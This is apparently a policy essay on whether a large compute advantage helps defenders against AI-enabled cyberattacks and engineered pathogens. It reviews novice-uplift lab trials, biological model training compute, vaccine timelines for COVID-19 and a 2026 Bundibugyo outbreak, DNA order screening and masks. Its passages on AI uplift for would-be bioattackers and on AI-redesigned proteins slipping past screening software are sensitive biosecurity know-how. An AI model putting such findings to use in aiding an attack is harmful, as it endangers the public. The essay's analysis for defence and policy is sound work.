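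Subsidies can pay for the compute. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, a hundred times the criminal group's yearly budget of $10 million. Justicz spent about $5,000 to find several working attacks. At that price, $1 billion would pay for similar searches at about 200,000 organizations.

Finding people to act on the results would be much harder. If each of the 200,000 organizations needed an engineer for a week, as a project in Patch the Planet gets, the work would take 20,000 engineers ten weeks. Red Hat and IBM say they are assigning that many engineers to Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort to find and repair flaws in open-source software. But Lightwell's engineers are supposed to produce patches, not install them at hospitals, and a hospital with twenty years of old equipment may need much more than a week. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's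 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told IT Brew that it is still unclear how much organizations with few resources will benefit from Glasswing.

OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities hands-on support as well as AI. It also recommends other safeguards where a patch would interrupt an essential service. For example, a hospital could move an old scanner to a separate network and let it exchange data with only one other computer. An attacker who knows about the flaw would then have to get into that computer first. AI could help plan the change, but someone would still have to reconnect the scanner and check that the doctors can see its images.

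## Would more compute protect against an engineered pathogen?

More compute would help defenders prepare for an engineered pathogen, but it would do little to speed up their response after its release. An attacker needs very little compute by the standards of AI companies, so the defenders' much larger supply doesn't limit the attacker. Defenders can design a vaccine in days, but need months to test it on people and manufacture it. Masks, clean air and early detection work against many pathogens, including new ones, and depend mostly on things other than chips.

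### Small models and cheap advice

A language model could guide an untrained attacker through work that used to take an expert, and a specialized biological model could help an expert attacker design something new. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that policies written for chatbots may have little effect on biological tools, since some apply only to models trained with a great deal of compute.

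Biological AI models need much less training compute than the largest language models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only a few have published estimates of their training compute, which range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. A single chip can complete the smallest of these training runs in less than a day. The largest used about a five-hundredth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4.

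An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A criminal group can rent 570 of these chips for $10 million a year, and could use them to repeat the largest run in about seven weeks if it had suitable data and people who knew how to use it. The group might not need to train anything, because about 23% of the models have public parameters. Apart from the leading language models, only 1.4% have any documented safeguards.

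Epoch AI doubts that compute is the main bottleneck for biological models. Progress seems to depend more on how much good data exists, and compute may matter even less for misuse. Epoch AI also found that training compute grew more slowly for biological models, at about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold for more specialized ones, compared with about fivefold for the largest general models.

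A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. This threshold was a thousandth of the one for other models, but AlphaFold was still far below it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

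Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together stood in for the work of producing a virus but used harmless material. Half of the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models of mid-2025 without the companies' safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

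The trial's main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. So few succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that AI made no difference.

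The other results suggest that AI helped a little. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, a larger share of participants completed the step with AI than without it.

None of this took much compute. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost tens of dollars at the prices CNAS gives for the most advanced models. In the one task where enough people succeeded to allow a comparison, those who used AI more didn't clearly do better. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

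### Why newer models may help more

The models in the trial often gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, 60 people with AI requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task, so fewer people failed at the hands-on work than the original count suggested.

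Participants could choose the combination using only a computer. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The trial therefore probably understates what a beginner could do with a current model, though nobody knows by how much.

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one test of practical virology, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%.

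A newer trial adds little evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test of whether Beam, a model from the AI developer Reflection, would help novices more than Kimi K3, which they could already download. Participants only wrote plans, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. No trial as large as Hong and colleagues' seems to have reported results for 2026 models yet.

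*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing figures from written tests with those from laboratories. It also predicts that the benefit of AI will depend on who uses it. A lone attacker gains information but still has to do the physical work. An organized group can divide that work among people with different skills, and an employee of a legitimate laboratory may already have the access that others lack. A state gains proportionally less because it already has experts, but even a small improvement could matter more for a state than for the others.

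### One success is enough

A biological attacker could reach the performance ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe early. If a pathogen can already spread around the world and kill millions of people, designing a deadlier one adds little to the threat. Defenders could run better models, and 25,000 times as many copies of them, without making a single successful attack any less dangerous.

Beginners are still far below this ceiling, as the 5.2% in the trial shows. For now, better models could raise their chance of succeeding at all, so it matters who has the best ones and for how long. Open-weight models lag the best ones by four months, which gives defenders only a short warning.

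Defending against an engineered pathogen costs much more than making one. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a summary of a RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, puts the cost of making a pathogen at perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the cost of vaccines, stockpiles and response at billions. If an attacker spends $300,000 and defenders spend $3 billion, the defenders spend 10,000 times as much. That comparison overstates the defenders' disadvantage a bit, because their stockpiles and clinics also protect people from natural diseases.

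Having 25,000 times as much compute doesn't mean defenders can manage a 10,000-fold cost disadvantage, because they can't exchange chips directly for doses of vaccine. They could sell the chips and spend the money on factories, but the protection would then come from the factories rather than from having more compute.

### Two days out of eleven months

Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on January 11, 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, the main efficacy trial began on July 27, and American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18. Design took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and the vaccine's authorization, so a computer that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days.

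How much a day matters depends on how fast the disease spreads. If cases double every *d* days and a response comes *t* days sooner, the number of infections at that moment is lower by a factor of

2 to the power *t*/*d*.

If cases double every five days, saving two days of design lowers the number of cases by a factor of about 1.3, while saving 60 days of trials and manufacture lowers it by a factor of about 4,000. The table also covers slower outbreaks.

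| Days saved | Cases double every 5 days | Every 20 days | Every 46 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 64 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.5 |

The large factors apply only early in an outbreak. If 1,000 people are infected and the number doubles every five days, it passes a billion after 100 days. Growth has to slow around then, because people avoid each other or become immune, and the virus runs out of people to infect.

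The 100 Days Mission is an international plan to have a vaccine ready for emergency use within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. Meeting that goal in 2020 could have given people a vaccine in the spring instead of in December. But even 100 days would be too long against an unchecked pathogen whose cases double every five days, so something else has to slow the spread until the vaccine arrives.

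### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

In 2026, a natural outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested how quickly the world can respond now that AI is much better. The virus is a rare relative of the Ebola virus, and it had no approved vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on May 17, according to Nairametrics' *Ebola vaccine production gets $8.5 million boost as outbreak turns second-deadliest ever* (2026).

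The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, signed its first contracts within two weeks. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the first volunteers received experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case. But the first vaccine designed for the Bundibugyo virus entered an efficacy trial only on November 30, 197 days after the emergency declaration. In 2020, Moderna took 198 days to get from the published coronavirus genome to its efficacy trial.

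By November 30, the country had over 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC*. An older Ebola vaccine had been in the same trial since October, in case it also worked against Bundibugyo. allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* says WHO expects results in early 2027.

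AI may still have made a difference, because developers had much less money than in 2020 and the outbreak was in a conflict zone. The outbreak also spread more slowly than COVID-19. Swissinfo's *Ebola vaccine* put reported cases at 4,449 on August 12, and CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026) put them at more than 7,200 on September 13. At that rate the total doubled about every 46 days, so a vaccine ready 60 days sooner would have arrived when there were about 2.5 times fewer cases, rather than 4,000 times fewer.

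The biggest improvement over earlier outbreaks came from officials reporting and deciding faster, not from vaccine design. In the West African epidemic that began in 2014, they declared an emergency 138 days after the first reports. In 2026, they took 12 days.

### Finding an outbreak sooner

After an attack, compute can probably save the most time in early detection. Software can compare genetic material from sewage or hospital samples with known organisms and flag sequences that are new or spreading quickly. It can also search thousands of clinic reports for an unusual cluster of symptoms, which would take people too long.

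Suppose a monitoring program detects a virus when one person in 1,000 is infected. A program ten times as sensitive would detect it at one in 10,000, almost 17 days earlier if infections double every five days. Some of that improvement could come from better analysis. The rest would require more samples, sequencing machines and people to collect and prepare the samples.

The 2026 Ebola outbreak spread for some time before anyone recognized it, according to an Ars Technica article on SoylentNews. By late May there were 1,041 confirmed and suspected cases. WHO's African office had launched an AI warning system in March, according to *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026). Such a system can analyze only the data it receives, and a clinic in a conflict zone may have nobody to send a sample. AI later helped compare the outbreak with earlier ones and map cases against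 areas of fighting where health workers might be in danger.

CEPI is also spending $3.9 million on forecasts that combine case reports, genetic data and people's movements, which should help researchers choose where to test vaccines. That is small compared with the more than $60 million CEPI committed to developing the vaccines, which suggests that a lack of compute wasn't limiting the forecasters.

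### Better candidates, not just faster ones

AI already helps scientists design possible drugs and vaccines. In 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues reported in Nature that a team of AI agents, guided by a human researcher, had designed 92 small antibody-like proteins to bind to the virus that causes COVID-19. In laboratory tests, two bound better to recent variants. That is a promising start for a drug, but it doesn't show that either protein would protect a patient.

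More compute may make such models better. Latent Space's *ESM*, a podcast episode about protein models from the research organization Biohub, says the models get predictably better at capturing biological structure and function as compute increases. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that data matters more, unless compute helps mostly where data is plentiful. Scientists have sequenced vast numbers of proteins but have far fewer records of which vaccines protected people.

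If better models do produce better vaccine candidates, the main benefit may be fewer failed trials. Suppose CEPI funds three vaccines, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 49%. If AI raises each vaccine's chance to 40%, it rises to 78%. An epidemic can spread for months while researchers start again after a failure, so avoiding one could matter far more than the two days that a faster design would save. But nobody has yet shown that AI raises success rates in large vaccine trials by anything like this much.

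Defenders can also do the design work before an attack. *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don't yet exist?*, from the vaccine alliance Gavi, raises the possibility of using AI to stay ahead of future pandemics. A vaccine meant for a whole family of viruses could go through safety trials before any outbreak, and a factory could practice making it. Researchers couldn't show in advance that it would work against a pathogen that doesn't exist, and an attacker might choose one from a different family. But finishing the safety trials early could save weeks or months, and a large lead in compute would let defenders prepare for more families.

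### The work between a design and a dose

In the laboratory, AI speeds up some kinds of work more than others. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. One skill they need is choosing the next experiment. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria, which the authors had based on what the laboratories actually decided. (A different choice might sometimes have been just as good.)

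The two top agents scored almost the same, though GPT-6 Astra took a median of five minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35. One-sentence hints showed that agents often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. Reilly and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, so they didn't test whether a larger budget would help.

Robots can remove part of the delay. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments and helped cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People chose the problem and supplied better materials partway through, so the model accounts for only part of the saving. The six rounds of experiments took six months. With more robots, scientists could run more experiments in each round, but they would still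 have to wait for the round to finish before they could learn from it.

Testing a vaccine on people is harder to speed up. A trial might need 150 cases of disease to show whether a vaccine works. If 15,000 participants are unvaccinated and 0.1% of them fall ill each week, collecting enough cases takes ten weeks, assuming the vaccine prevents nearly all cases in the other 15,000. Researchers could halve the wait by recruiting twice as many people, or shorten it by using good forecasts to recruit where the disease is about to spread. They can't calculate in advance how well the vaccine works, so they have to run the trial to find out.

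They also need permission, clinics and experienced staff. WXXI News' *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026) reports that a division of the US National Institutes of Health that helped run vaccine trials during the West African epidemic no longer exists. Elizabeth Higgs, who used to work there, said that if the outbreak had come two years earlier, the division would already have mounted an emergency response. WHO and its partners had to arrange trials without it.

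Funders can speed up manufacturing by paying for production capacity before anyone knows whether a vaccine works. Gavi approved up to $40 million to help companies do this for their Bundibugyo vaccines, according to Swissinfo. CEPI promised another laboratory up to $8.5 million to make doses for trials. If a vaccine fails, much of that money is lost, but if it works, the factory is ready months earlier. AI can help plan production and find faults, but a factory still needs tanks, filters, vials and trained workers.

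Distributing a vaccine also takes people. The Bundibugyo trial vaccinates the contacts of infected patients, so health workers have to find those contacts and persuade them to take part, which can be dangerous in a conflict zone. Better maps can help the workers choose a safer route, but the workers still have to make the trip in person.

In 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, a large investment in the parts of biodefence that compute can help with. The lab is meant to detect threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* describes £100 million in government funding. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for using their models and computers, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. The full £200 million would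 rent about 15,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, 27 times as many as the $10 million group can afford. It is also more than four times what CEPI committed to the Bundibugyo vaccine candidates, so defenders seem to find it easier to get compute than to pay for trials.

### Checking orders for DNA

Another way to stop an attack is to make the materials harder to get. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Like chip controls, this screening is a form of denial, but it restricts biological materials instead of chips, so cheaper AI training doesn't directly weaken it.

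AI can also weaken screening by redesigning harmful proteins so that their sequences are unfamiliar. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in Science that they had used AI to design more than 70,000 new versions of 72 harmful proteins, and that screening software missed many of them. The researchers warned the software's developers before publishing. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful.

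A lead in AI is clearly useful here. If defenders have a new design tool before attackers do, they can test the screening software against it and fix the gaps. One update can then protect every company that installs it, like a patch for widely used software. Testing and screening each need far less than 1% of American compute.

The update doesn't affect companies that don't screen their orders, and an attacker would presumably prefer those. Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines. Governments can require screening by law and test whether companies comply, but they need agreement from many countries to close the gaps. Closing them would probably protect people better than raising the share of suspicious sequences caught from 97% to 99% at companies that already screen carefully.

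### Protection against an unknown pathogen

A vaccine works against particular pathogens, so defenders have to know which one they are facing. A good mask filters the air whether or not anyone has identified the virus in it. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can also remove or kill many kinds of germs in indoor air. Offices and schools could install this equipment years before an attack, so it would protect people even before anyone noticed an outbreak.

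These measures can slow an outbreak even if they are imperfect. Suppose each infected person infects two others after five days, so infections double every five days. If masks and cleaner air prevent 40% of those infections, each person infects 1.2 others and infections double every 19 days. An outbreak that starts with 1,000 infections then reaches about 38,000 after 100 days, instead of a billion. If the measures prevent more than half of the infections, the outbreak shrinks.

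Even a poor mask helps if everyone wears one. If masks block a quarter of the infectious particles people breathe out and a quarter of the rest as others breathe in, 44% fewer get through. But people take masks off to eat, wear them loosely and infect their families at home, so the effect on a whole population is much less certain than a filter's performance in a laboratory. Masks and clean air would also do much less against a disease like Ebola, which spreads through bodily fluids. Health workers treating it need gloves, protective clothing and a way to isolate patients.

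None of this equipment needs much compute, but money spent on compute can't be spent on the equipment. Renting 1% of American chips for a year would cost about $2.4 billion. If a reusable mask with good filters costs $30, the same money would buy 80 million of them, enough for the people who keep food, water, power and hospitals running. A government worried about an engineered pathogen should probably buy the masks first. The case for spending more on compute gets stronger once the masks are in storage, because extra masks, like extra compute, have diminishing returns.

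### Does biology favor the attacker?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he thinks future technology might shift the balance toward defense. The RAND report that Turner summarizes reaches a similar conclusion about the present, because pathogens spread faster than defenders can make vaccines and attacking costs less than defending. Defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens and any new variants, but an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also keep trying after they fail, and a single success could be catastrophic. Defenders' one advantage is better access to money, equipment and knowledge, and it may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

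Masks and clean air work against a wider variety of pathogens than the other defenses, because defenders don't need a different filter for each one. They also give vaccine makers more time. Turner therefore recommends air disinfection, rapid tests and other defenses that work against many threats, along with DNA screening and faster vaccine approval.

The claim about failure seems too strong. An attack that infects 100 people before health workers contain it causes terrible harm, but not a global catastrophe. Defenders who miss an attack at one stage can still stop it at a later one, as with layers of security on a computer network. Failed attempts can also lead the police to the attacker. But a pathogen that spreads before people have symptoms might get through several of these stages before anyone notices.

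A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct rejects the question, arguing that no technology has a single offense-defense balance because the ratio depends on who is fighting, what they want and what else they can do. In its example, the ratio changes with the attacker's goal even though both sides have the same weapons. One country needs three times as much money as its neighbor to conquer half of the neighbor's territory, but conquering all of it costs no more than defending it, because the neighbor's small population has to spread out.

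In biology too, the offense-defense ratio *k* needs a separate estimate for each kind of attack. An attacker may want to poison the guests at one event or start a pandemic, and clean air may help a lot against one pathogen and hardly at all against another. The ratio also varies between countries, since one with stored masks and good hospitals is much harder to harm than one without them.

The Course Correct's main concern is conflicts between states, where it isn't obvious in advance who will attack. It accepts that everybody else can be treated as the defender against a lone bioterrorist. In that case, critics and supporters of Amodei's view disagree less than they seem to, because both want more defenses that work against many pathogens.

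Some defenses could make an attack by a state more likely. In another of the essay's examples, a country has never used its biological weapons because it fears the disease would spread back to its own people. Its neighbor then builds walls along the border, which also protect the armed country and give it less reason to hold back. A secret vaccine could have the same effect if a government gave it only to its own citizens. Sharing vaccines and masks with other countries would reduce that danger because the attacker could harm fewer people.
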